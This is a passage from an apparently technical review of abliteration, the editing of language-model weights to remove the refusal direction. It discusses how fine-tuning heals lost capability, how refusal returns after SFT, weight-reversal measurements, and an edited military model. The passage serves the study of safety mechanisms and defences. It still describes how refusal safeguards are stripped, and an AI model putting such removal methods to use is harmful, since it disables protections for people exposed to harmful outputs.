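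This kind of overlap can distort even the four-cell comparison. Suppose the original model scores 70, the edited model scores 64, and both reach 95 after training because they have memorised most of the answers. The gap has closed from six points to zero, which the formula counts as complete repair, although the edited model may be as damaged as before on questions it has not seen. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training measurements cannot reveal the problem, because loss falls and accuracy rises just as they would with real improvement. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as scores on withheld variants of the benchmark or on questions written after the training data was collected.

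Answer format is a less obvious cause. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* graded GSM8K by strict matching, which gives no credit for a correct number in a form the grading program doesn't recognise. Suppose a model solves 73% of the problems before the edit, after it and after healing. If 3% of the original model's answers are correct but in an unrecognised form, it scores 70. If the edit raises that share to 9%, the score falls to 64, and if healing then lowers it to 4%, the score rises to 69. The recovery rate is again 83%, even though the model solved the same share of problems throughout.

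Whether this counts as repair depends partly on how the word is defined. The edit disturbed something and the training corrected it, but a person reading the answers would hardly have noticed either change. Giving the original model the same training would show whether the training improves formatting in any model or only in the edited one. To show that formatting caused the gain, someone would also have to regrade the same answers by the final number alone.

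## Does further training undo the edit?

A benchmark score can recover whether or not training has restored the weights that the edit changed. Checking the weights requires comparing them before the edit, after the edit and after the training. Glass and colleagues made this comparison in an EMNLP 2026 paper. In some of their models, most of the refusal came back even though the training had reversed less than 1% of the edit. They measured refusal and answer length rather than lost capability, so their results apply to restoring capability only by analogy.

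### The return of refusal

Glass and colleagues removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models from three families, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained one copy of each edited model with SFT on general instructions and answers, and another with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model writes answers, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

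Both kinds of training pushed the models slightly towards refusal, though neither was meant to restore it. About one SFT example in a thousand was a refusal, and the scoring model scored harmful answers low. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and had another language model judge whether it refused. A warning followed by the requested content counted as compliance.

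| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Original, then SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

The edit cut the mean refusal rate from 90% to 6%. SFT raised it to 61%, ranging from 45% in Llama-3-8B to 86% in Qwen3-14B. After RLHF it was 7%, and no model exceeded 14%. A rate based on 100 requests can be off by about ten points either way, far too little to explain the rise after SFT.

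To express how much of an edit's effect survives training, Glass and colleagues define a preservation score:

preservation = (original − trained) / (original − edited)

For Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, this is

(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47

so 47% of the edit's effect on refusal survived. The score is 1 if the effect is intact and 0 if the behaviour has returned to its original level. It equals one minus the recovery rate, here applied to refusal instead of a benchmark score. The mean was 0.31 after SFT and 0.98 after RLHF. SOLAR scored −0.04 after SFT, because it ended up refusing slightly more often than the original.

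The control models, in the last column of the table, were unedited and kept refusing after the same SFT, at a mean rate of 94%. The average gap between edited and unedited models therefore narrowed from 84 points to 33, a large but incomplete recovery.

Glass and colleagues take this control as evidence that SFT reversed the edit's effect and did not simply make every model refuse more. The control can't fully separate these explanations, because only SOLAR's refusal rate had room to rise, and it did rise. A better control would be a model that had never learned to refuse. If the same SFT also raised that model's refusal rate to 61%, the edited models might have learned refusal from scratch instead of recovering it.

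### Why SFT and RLHF gave different results

The SFT and RLHF runs used different data and settings, so the contrast between 61% and 7% does not show that SFT restores refusal and RLHF leaves it absent. Glass and colleagues decline to compare the runs for this reason. The SFT data included refusals for the model to copy, whereas the RLHF data contained only requests. RLHF could therefore reward a refusal only when the model produced one, which a model that refuses 6% of harmful requests rarely does.

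Their own explanation is that an edit's effect fades to the extent that training works against it. They tested this with a second edit, which strengthened a direction associated with brief answers. The SFT data contained little that opposed brevity, and the effect mostly survived. The edit reduced mean answer length from 108 tokens to 61, and the mean was 69 after SFT and 59 after RLHF.

SOLAR is an exception. The edit shortened its answers from 127 tokens to 72, and SFT brought them back to 128, although the data hardly opposed brevity. SFT might lengthen SOLAR's answers even without the edit, but the published control for answer length covers only RLHF. Glass and colleagues also did not vary the share of opposing examples, so their explanation rests on comparing two quite different behaviours.

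Five repeats of one condition, Qwen3-14B with the refusal edit followed by RLHF, gave refusal rates between 13% and 16%. This suggests the result for that condition is consistent, but RLHF barely changed refusal there, so the repeats give little idea of how much SFT runs would vary.

### Two measures of what happened to the weights

The edited matrix is W − r rᵀW. The row rᵀW has one number for each input to W, the amount that input adds along r. A complete edit sets all of these numbers to zero. Training could undo the edit by restoring the old row, and Glass and colleagues used two measures to check whether it did.

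The vector recovery ratio compares the row's length at the three stages:

ρ = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_original‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖)

This has the same form as the recovery rate but uses the length of the row instead of a score. It is 0 if the matrix writes no more along r than it did just after the edit, and 1 if it writes as strongly along r as it did before the edit.

A row can regain its length without regaining its content, however. The reversal fraction takes account of this. Let E = W_edited − W_original be the change made by the edit, and U = W_trained − W_edited the change made by training. Then

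reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖E‖² is the same sum for E with itself. If training exactly cancels the edit, U = −E and the fraction is 1. If the two changes have nothing to do with each other, it is close to 0.

Suppose a matrix has only two inputs and its original row is (10, 0), so that only the first input contributes along r. The edit turns the row into (0, 0). Three possible results of training are:

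| Row after training | Vector recovery ratio | Reversal fraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| (10, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 10) | 100% | 0% |
| (0.01, 0.14) | 1.4% | 0.1% |

With the row (0, 10), the matrix writes along r as strongly as before, but in response to the wrong input. If the first input signalled a harmful request and the second a question about cooking, the matrix would now write along r for cooking questions instead of harmful requests.

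The row (0.01, 0.14) is close to what Glass and colleagues found. Across their 20 training runs, the vector recovery ratio averaged 0.4% and never reached 2%. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79%. Even in the models with the refusal edit and SFT, where behaviour changed most, the vector recovery ratio averaged 1.0%.

### The cosine of 0.071

Training changed the edited direction more than most, so a lack of change there does not explain why both figures are small. Glass and colleagues compared the size of the update along the edited direction with its size along 1,000 random directions, and found that it was on average 2.9 times as large along the edited direction. But the changes bore little resemblance to what the edit had removed.

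The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean cosine between the update along r, which is the row rᵀU, and the original row rᵀW was 0.071. The rows in the example, (0.01, 0.14) and (10, 0), have the same cosine. It is low because nearly all of the new row's weight is on an input that had zero weight in the old row. For a complete edit, the reversal fraction is the vector recovery ratio multiplied by this cosine, here 1.4% × 0.071 = 0.1%.

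Glass and colleagues write that about 93% of the update along the edited direction points away from the axis that would undo the edit. They seem to have subtracted the cosine, 0.071, from 1. Measured by squared length, the aligned part is 0.071², or about 0.5%, so their conclusion is stronger than they state. However, 0.071 is larger than the cosine typical of two random vectors with 4,000 entries, which is about 0.016 in size, so training may lean very slightly towards restoring the old row.

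The cosine comes from only six runs, all on the three Llama models, where the edit removed r completely. The edit was partial and varied by layer in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR. The largest reversal fraction, 0.79%, was in SOLAR with the refusal edit and SFT, the run in which behaviour also returned most fully. Over all 20 runs, the correlation between the recovery of behaviour and the vector recovery ratio was 0.23, which is not statistically significant. With so few runs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could exist. Even if it does, it is unclear how reversing less than 1% of an edit could bring back most of a behaviour.

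These measurements cover the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream, but not the token embeddings or the matrices that attention uses to read the stream. (The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token separately.) The measurements would also miss a later layer that had learned to amplify a very weak signal along r. Blocking the component along r in the trained model and checking whether it still refused would test for this. Glass and colleagues expect that the original direction no longer controls the recovered refusal, but they did not run such a test.

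A search found no independent replication. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* reaches the same conclusion, but it is an earlier workshop version of the same study.

### How refusal can return around the edit

The edit prevents the model from writing along r, but the activations for harmful and harmless requests usually differ along other directions too. In the earlier example of a three-dimensional residual stream with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), suppose that after the edit a harmful request gives (0.8, −0.6, 3) and a harmless one gives (0.8, −0.6, 2). Neither has any component along r, but a later layer can learn to start a refusal whenever the third coordinate is above 2.5. Training then only has to change how that layer reads the stream, so the edited matrices can stay as they are, with a reversal fraction of zero.

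A real model may have many ways to produce a refusal, and gradient descent has no particular tendency to restore the one the edit removed. This is because SFT trains the model to output the words of a refusal, regardless of how it computes them.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, show that models can build alternative refusal directions. To make refusal harder to disable, they found a model's refusal direction, blocked it and trained the model to refuse without it. They then found the new refusal direction, blocked both and trained again, and repeated this process. The trained models had several refusal directions, each able to trigger refusal when the others were blocked. Across five models, the training cut the success rate of attacks that use manipulative prompts by 90 to 97%.

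Coalson and Hong blocked the original refusal direction throughout training, so no change to the weights could restore it. In the experiment by Glass and colleagues, that direction was available, but training hardly used it. Coalson and Hong therefore show that a model can learn to refuse along new directions, but not that the edited models of Glass and colleagues did so. Glass and colleagues did not trace the new pathway, which may have consisted of circuits that already existed.

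Networks also reorganise after other kinds of damage. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) took models trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text, removed neurons that were important for particular concepts, and then retrained the models. Performance returned within a few passes through the data. The concepts were now spread differently over the neurons, and some neurons responded to both old and new concepts.

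Work on factual edits gives a more direct example. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, changed individual facts in language models by editing weights, then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. Many of the edited facts disappeared, even when they trained only the layers that the edit had not touched. In that case, the model's answers changed although the edited weights stayed the same. More edits disappeared this way than when they trained every layer, but that comparison is not settled, because Wen (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, reports contrary results.

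There is also evidence that training can undo an edit by moving the weights back along the same line. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines networks that learn logical clauses, a setting simple enough for researchers to read each clause directly from the weights. When they erased a clause and then trained the network on unrelated ones, the erased clause could re-emerge. The weight changes in this training were almost exactly parallel to the erasure, whereas in the Llama models they were nearly perpendicular to it. One possible reason is that each comparison involved only the few weights belonging to a clause, which leaves a network fewer other ways to recover. The result at least shows that training does not always recover through weight changes unrelated to the edit.

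### LoRA

Glass and colleagues trained all the weights of their models because they considered this the harshest test of an edit. They expected LoRA to preserve the edit at least as well, since it can make fewer kinds of change. They did not test LoRA, and their argument is not conclusive, because even the smallest LoRA correction could in principle reverse the edit.

Cheng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA for factual edits. On one set of facts, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate by 38% on average and LoRA by about 29%. This seems to support the expectation, but the full fine-tuning average depends heavily on Llama 2, where the rate fell by 74%. In the other two models, LoRA did more damage. In GPT-J, for example, LoRA lowered the rate by about a fifth and full fine-tuning by less than 5%. These figures also measure whether the edited facts survived, not whether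 the weights returned to their old values, so they can't be used as a reversal fraction.

### DPO spreads its effect over many neurons

Labonne used DPO to restore his models' capability, which Glass and colleagues did not do. Research on how DPO makes models less toxic gives some idea of how it changes the weights.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, write less toxic text. They found that the model still had the ability to produce toxic text but bypassed it, and they could easily bring the toxic behaviour back. Each MLP neuron in the model adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. The researchers attributed most of the reduction in toxicity to a few of these neurons, which promote toxic words and became less active after training.

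Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the suspected neurons to their post-DPO activations and left everything else unchanged. If those neurons were responsible, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does with DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the top 256 suspected neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Across the four models, the suspected neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction.

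The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, so the net benefit was the difference between two large sums. When Yang and colleagues transferred only the helpful shifts, in about 239,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell to 0.278, most of the way to the DPO result.

*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as roughly adding a single direction to the model's internal state. When the model chooses between two next tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities is the dot product of the final state h with a fixed vector v, so the most direct way to favour one token is to move h along v. This is compatible with a change spread across many neurons, because thousands of them can each supply a small part of one movement. Yang and colleagues reproduced the DPO score of 0.241 by changing the activations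 of 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons by 1% each, using a single toxicity direction to set the sign of each change.

If DPO restores capability in the same way, a healed model's score would come from many small adjustments rather than from a single repaired component. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments concerned toxicity in models that had not been abliterated.

They also do not show whether DPO would reverse the edit. Yang and colleagues found that each neuron's vector had a cosine of 0.99 with its earlier value, so the weights had barely changed, but abliteration barely changes them either. If 5% of a vector's length lies along r, removing that part leaves a cosine of √(1 − 0.05²), or about 0.999, with the original vector. The vectors could therefore have a cosine of 0.99 with their earlier values whether DPO reversed the whole edit or none of it.

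### What this means for a healed model

A healed model's return to its original score is no evidence that its weights have returned to their original values. After healing, Daredevil-8B's average on four tests matched the original to two decimal places, but the edit could still be almost entirely in place. Labonne published the original, edited and healed models, so anyone could calculate the reversal fraction, but a search found no one who had.

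A low reversal fraction would not be evidence against repair, because a later layer could restore the capability by learning to amplify a weakened signal, as in the earlier arithmetic example, while the edited matrices stay the same. Whether lost capability returns this way is unknown. Refusal may also be easier to recover than arithmetic, since a model can refuse with much the same sentence every time.

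Refusal has to be measured again after healing, because the rate measured just after the edit may be far below the healed model's rate, as it was for all five models after SFT. Further training does not always make a model refuse more. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that fine-tuning three unedited models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue could weaken refusal. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned unedited models as a control, the models refused as often as before or more often. The studies used different training data, which probably matters, so neither result can predict how a particular healing run will affect refusal.

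The model's answers still need to be tested even if the original refusal direction has been checked, because fine-tuning can change the direction. Du and colleagues recalculated it during training and found that it drifted steadily in all three models, most sharply in the first pass through the data. A penalty that limited changes along the original direction also limited the loss of refusal, which suggests that the drift partly caused that loss. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position where the direction is found. The same paper shows that the old direction can still have an effect. Strengthening it in a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%.

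After SFT, the five edited models still complied with 39% of the harmful requests on average. SOLAR's refusal rate was close to its original rate, but it may not have refused the same requests. All 100 requests were plain, so the rates do not show how the retrained models would respond to the manipulative prompts that Coalson and Hong used.

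## What the edit breaks, and what recovery can reveal about it

In experiments by Glass and colleagues, refusal returned even though the edited weights barely moved from their post-edit values. A recovered benchmark score therefore does not show what the edit broke. A capability loss has at least four possible explanations, and each leads to different expectations about further training.

### Four explanations of the loss

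The refusal direction r may also have carried information that the model needed for other tasks, in which case the edit removed that information too. A better estimate of r would not prevent this loss, because refusal and the other information would share the same direction.

A better estimate would help if the estimated direction contains ordinary, harmless activity. Since r is the difference between two averages, it also picks up anything else that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Suppose the averages differ by 3 units along a pure refusal axis and by 1 unit along a chemistry axis, because more of the harmful prompts were about chemistry. The estimated direction is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32). Removing it turns a pure chemistry signal, (0, 1), into (−0.3, 0.9), and a pure refusal signal, (1, 0), into (0.1, −0.3). The edit weakens and tilts a harmless feature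 and leaves a little of the refusal signal behind.

There is some evidence that the estimate depends on the choice of prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction from each of 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to requests with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them to the residual stream had nearly the same effect on the refusal rate. Perhaps each direction has a common part that controls refusal and a part specific to its prompts. With a cosine of 0.5, the specific part would make up about half of the squared length. Joad and colleagues link such differences to the style and subject of a refusal, so the specific part need not be ordinary activity. Young cites a more direct result by Petrov, who used harmless prompts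 on the same topics as the harmful ones and found that the difference between the averages no longer controlled refusal.

The edit may also reduce capability by changing the scale of activations, so that later layers receive familiar signals at strengths they weren't trained on. Some newer editing methods limit this effect by restoring the matrix rows to their original lengths.

Finally, the edit may have been stronger or wider than necessary, for example by changing layers that contributed little to refusal. This explanation concerns the amount of damage rather than its kind, so it is compatible with any of the others.

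The predictions in this table are inferences from how the edit works, not experimental results.

| Cause of the loss | Speed of recovery | Tasks that return | Tasks that may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information along r | Slow, unless the model also holds the information elsewhere | Those that the training data exercise | Those that need the lost distinction and are missing from the data |
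| Harmless activity in the estimate | Fairly quick, because the edit weakens most features without erasing them | Most of them | Those that depend on whatever else differed between the prompt sets |
| Changed scales | Quick, because a few rescalings correct it | All of them, whatever the data cover | Few or none |
| Too strong or wide an edit | Slower the stronger the edit | The lightly damaged ones first | Those that depended on several of the edited layers |

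Labonne reported that every score recovered except GSM8K. The remaining GSM8K gap was within the noise, so it does not count against changed scales, as a larger gap would. Experiments on other kinds of damage suggest that the speed of recovery is a poor guide to what the edit broke, although it looks like the easiest prediction to test because it only requires plotting a score during training.

### Quick recovery from large damage

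Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted a block of consecutive layers from each of seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. The layers after the gap still receive a usable residual stream, but without the deleted layers' contributions. The researchers then briefly trained the rest of the model on ordinary web text, which they also called healing.

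With this careful choice, the Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU scores even without healing until about half of the layers were removed, and then dropped to the level of guessing. Healing raised the scores modestly and delayed the drop slightly.

Healing made a much larger difference after a cruder choice of layers. When Gromov and colleagues simply deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the very last, its MMLU score soon fell nearly to the level of guessing. Healing then brought it close to the score of the carefully pruned model and used at most 328 million tokens of text, whereas pretraining uses trillions. The researchers concluded that the training had repaired the mismatch at the cut rather than taught the model new knowledge.

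Quick recovery would be good evidence of slight damage only if severely damaged models usually recovered slowly. Suppose 90% of slightly damaged models and 75% of severely damaged ones recover in a short training run. A quick recovery then multiplies the odds of slight damage by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.

This limits how far Labonne's short training run supports the argument for repair. The quick recovery does suggest that the knowledge had survived, but it doesn't show that the edit had removed little, because the pruned models also recovered quickly without regaining their missing layers. Their recovery was also incomplete, since after healing they predicted ordinary text slightly worse with every further layer removed, even where their MMLU scores had barely changed.

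Healing can also make it hard to tell from a model's score which layers were removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing layers to delete: by how much each deletion affects accuracy, by how similar a layer's input and output are, and at random. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. With a quarter of their layers deleted, healed models scored 60.5 when layers were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when chosen by similarity, and random deletion did about as well. The differences became clear only when half the layers were deleted, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for similarity and 20.5 for random deletion. The researchers picked the best point in each training run by its test score, which probably makes all these scores somewhat too high.

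The same study shows why a small change to a model can do harm. One layer of the OLMo model hardly altered the direction of the residual stream, yet removing that layer cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues describe a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small difference. If a layer adds 0.01 along some direction and each of the next four layers multiplies that component by 5, it grows to 6.25. Abliteration could likewise remove a component that is small at first but would have grown large by the time it affected the answer.

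The tasks on which training fails to restore performance are more informative than the speed of recovery. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several chat models and trained what was left on the intact models' answers. One Llama model regained nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% of its original performance on tasks that require a written answer, such as mathematics and code.

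The gap persisted when the researchers trained all the weights on problems from GSM8K's own training set:

| Model | Original | Pruned | Best score after training | Recovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 | 72% |

Mistral-7B originally scored 46.1% but reached only 11.3%. More training may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a model that other developers had stripped of half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after some further fine-tuning, its GSM8K score was only about half the original. The researchers do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

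Removing a single direction takes far less out of a model than pruning a quarter of its layers, so an abliterated model should be easier to repair. But multiple-choice tests alone would have overestimated how well the pruned models recovered.

### Compensation without training

Some of the damage may disappear before any fine-tuning begins. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early study of such self-repair, reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might therefore teach it to compensate for missing parts.

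Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much models compensate for changes to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct next token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far the logit fell. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

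Many heads in the later layers of several models showed such compensation, but it was incomplete and erratic. For a single head, it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. If removing a head changes S to a smaller number S′, the score changes by

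Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

If a head's direct effect on a score of 10 falls from 0.5 to zero and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, a smaller drop than the 0.5 the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to this rescaling. A change in scale is therefore not always harmful, since it can strengthen the signals that remain.

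Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 0.5 and these neurons usually subtract 0.2, removing the head loses the model only 0.3, because the neurons no longer have anything to cancel.

Young points out that later layers could compensate for abliteration too, but did not measure whether they do. If they do, the capability loss understates how much the edit removed, and healing may partly work by strengthening compensation that already exists. Both ideas are inferences from quite different experiments. Rushing and Nanda disabled one head at a time while the model ran, whereas abliteration permanently removes one direction from the output of many layers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which concerns recovery from corrupted inputs, describes switching off groups of heads to see whether that recovery depends on them.

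### Uneven losses in a military model

The size of a loss and the speed of recovery are both ambiguous, but the pattern of losses across tasks may help to separate the explanations. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (March 2026) measured this pattern at many edit strengths in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They edited EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that their company had trained for military use. Before the edit, it answered only 3% of a set of questions that US Army veterans wrote as realistic requests a model might refuse as unsafe.

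The table shows four of the edited versions. The KL divergence is for the prompts that guided the edit. The last five columns give relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 45% would appear as −10%.

| KL divergence | Veterans' questions answered | Military average | HR questions | General average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.43 | 69.5% | −2.0% | −4.0% | −2.3% | +0.3% | −13.0% |
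| 0.60 | 79.6% | −4.8% | −11.5% | −3.0% | +0.6% | −13.9% |
| 1.22 | 93.1% | −14.3% | −28.0% | −5.6% | +0.8% | −17.3% |
| 2.62 | 82.7% | −34.2% | −46.0% | −10.3% | −1.7% | −21.8% |

The last two rows support the idea that an edit can be too strong. From the first of these to the second, the average military loss more than doubled, yet the model answered fewer of the veterans' questions. Excess strength cannot explain every loss, however, because TruthfulQA had already fallen by 13% in the first row of the table, where the other averages had barely changed.

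That early fall in the TruthfulQA score may mean that the removed direction carried something the benchmark tests, such as a reluctance to agree with a false but popular claim. This is speculation, and the evidence from Labonne's two edited models is mixed, since TruthfulQA fell in one and rose in the other. It would also be hard to confirm by healing the edited model, because ordinary preference training tends to raise TruthfulQA scores even in undamaged models.

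The military results do not fit a simple version of the idea that scores fall most on related subjects. If the edit mainly removed information about violence and weapons, scores should have fallen more on combat questions than on administrative ones. In the third row's model, scores fell by 8.4% on the combat arms test, 28% on the HR test and 24% on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft. Test quality may account for some of the difference, because subject experts had checked the combat questions but not the other two sets. FitzGerald and colleagues read through answers to questions that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong, and found no major pattern. The edited model's reasoning was as long as before but more often wrong.

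A developer who checked only the general benchmarks would also have underestimated the damage to the model's intended military work. At the highest answer rate, scores fell by an average of 5.6% on general tests and 14.3% on military ones.

### Why GSM8K may be sensitive

GSM8K may be sensitive to the edit because mathematics shares circuits with refusal, so removing refusal also damages mathematics. A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long chain of steps.

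Under the second idea, slight damage to each step could cause a large drop in score. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested a publicly released edited version of Gemma 3 12B, which scored 18.2% lower (relative) on GSM8K than the original. If a problem takes eight independent steps, each step has to become only about 2.5% less reliable to produce that drop, because 0.975⁸ is about 0.82.

That model's scores also fell outside mathematics. They dropped 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 17.7% on MMLU-Pro, but only 1.2% on an easy set of school science questions. This looks more like general damage that shows on difficult questions than damage to a circuit shared by refusal and arithmetic.

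EdgeRunner 20B does not fit either idea well. Its GSM8K score did not fall by a statistically significant amount at any edit strength, even when its military average was down by 34%. Such a strong edit should have damaged arithmetic if arithmetic shared circuits with refusal in this model, and errors should have accumulated if the edit had made every step less reliable. Perhaps the arithmetic steps were intact, or the model corrected its mistakes as it reasoned. In either case, GSM8K is not a reliable early warning of damage in every model.

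Gromov and colleagues tested the effect of long chains more directly by pruning layers from Llama-2-70B. They asked whether pruning hurts reasoning itself or any task in which a model writes many tokens before answering. GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as they removed layers, while MMLU scores held up, even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. HellaSwag requires no written reasoning, so the length of the answer did not seem to be the cause.

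That conclusion depends partly on which layers the researchers removed. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B based on their effect on accuracy, the model's HellaSwag score stayed high after several removals, and its GSM8K score fell only slightly after two.

To test arithmetic without long chains of reasoning, Shrestha and colleagues gave pruned models 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing certain middle layers of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. The deletions had damaged arithmetic itself, which probably explains some of the GSM8K failures. Performance on summarising news articles remained fairly stable after most deletions, although summaries also require many tokens. A single error is much less likely to ruin a summary than a calculation.

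Pruning deletes whole layers, including any that perform arithmetic, so these results do not show that arithmetic shares anything with refusal. The same short sums would be a useful test of an abliterated model. If accuracy on single sums fell by 2.5%, accumulated errors could account for an 18% fall on eight-step problems. A much larger fall on the single sums would indicate direct damage to arithmetic. If the sums were unaffected, the fall on eight-step problems would have to have another cause, such as misreading the question.

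Code may be at least as fragile as mathematics. In one edited Gemma-4-31B, Young measured an average loss of 21.4 points, but the model lost 53.0 points on one programming test, 33.6 on another, and only 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. A program, like a calculation, can fail because of one small error.

Young's other measurements fit the idea that damage accumulates during an answer. Across 56 modified models, the change in capability was almost uncorrelated with KL divergence at the first token (−0.03) but moderately correlated with a measure of divergence over whole answers (−0.48), so models that had moved further from the original tended to lose more capability. These correlations can't be used to tell many small errors from a few serious ones.

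### Changed decisions on tasks without refusals

Abliteration can also change a model's behavior in ways that can't be scored against a right answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, draft, July 2026) compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with edited versions released by a single developer. Each model played a fund's research director, read the same analysts' notes and debate transcripts, and bet on whether a stock would go up or down.

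The experiment covered 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks. Each of the four models made five decisions per stock per week, for a total of 21,600. The unedited models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly stock movements are also close to random, so skill could do little to improve a model's results.

The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, and Fafuła had predicted an increase before collecting the data. A rising market cannot explain the difference, because both versions of each model received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

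Both edited models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's average stated confidence fell by 0.008, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. Fafuła argues that this difference counts against the idea that the edit simply removes a restraint on what a model expresses, since that should have made both models more confident. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%.

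General damage seems an unlikely cause, because all the models produced valid output every time and the edited Qwen followed the task's instructions as well as the original. But these checks would not detect subtler losses. Fafuła tested only one task, in Polish, with models from one developer whose exact method is not public. The edit may have made the models more agreeable or positive in general, and the results cannot distinguish this from a specific change in their attitudes to risk.

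Whether healing would correct such changes is still unknown. Neither Fafuła nor FitzGerald and colleagues trained their edited models further, and Fafuła's proposed follow-ups do not include a healed model. A test would have to repeat the same decisions with both the healed model and the original model given the same training, because preference training may itself change how confident or optimistic a model is.

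DPO does not pull a model towards the original, so the earlier balance of optimism and doubt would return only if the preference data happened to favour it or some other repair restored it. The same applies to the military model's knowledge of HR rules or the C-130, which general preference data are unlikely to cover. The model's GSM8K score would not show whether that knowledge had returned, because the edit did not significantly lower the score.

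## Can capability loss protect open models?

A developer who releases an open model cannot stop anyone from editing it, but can try to make the edit damage the model's other abilities. If removing refusal also ruined the model's mathematics or its prose, fewer people might do it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, assumes that anyone who removes refusal wants to keep the model's general capability. If this is true, the capability loss that practitioners try to repair by fine-tuning also deters people from removing refusal, and developers have a reason to make it larger.

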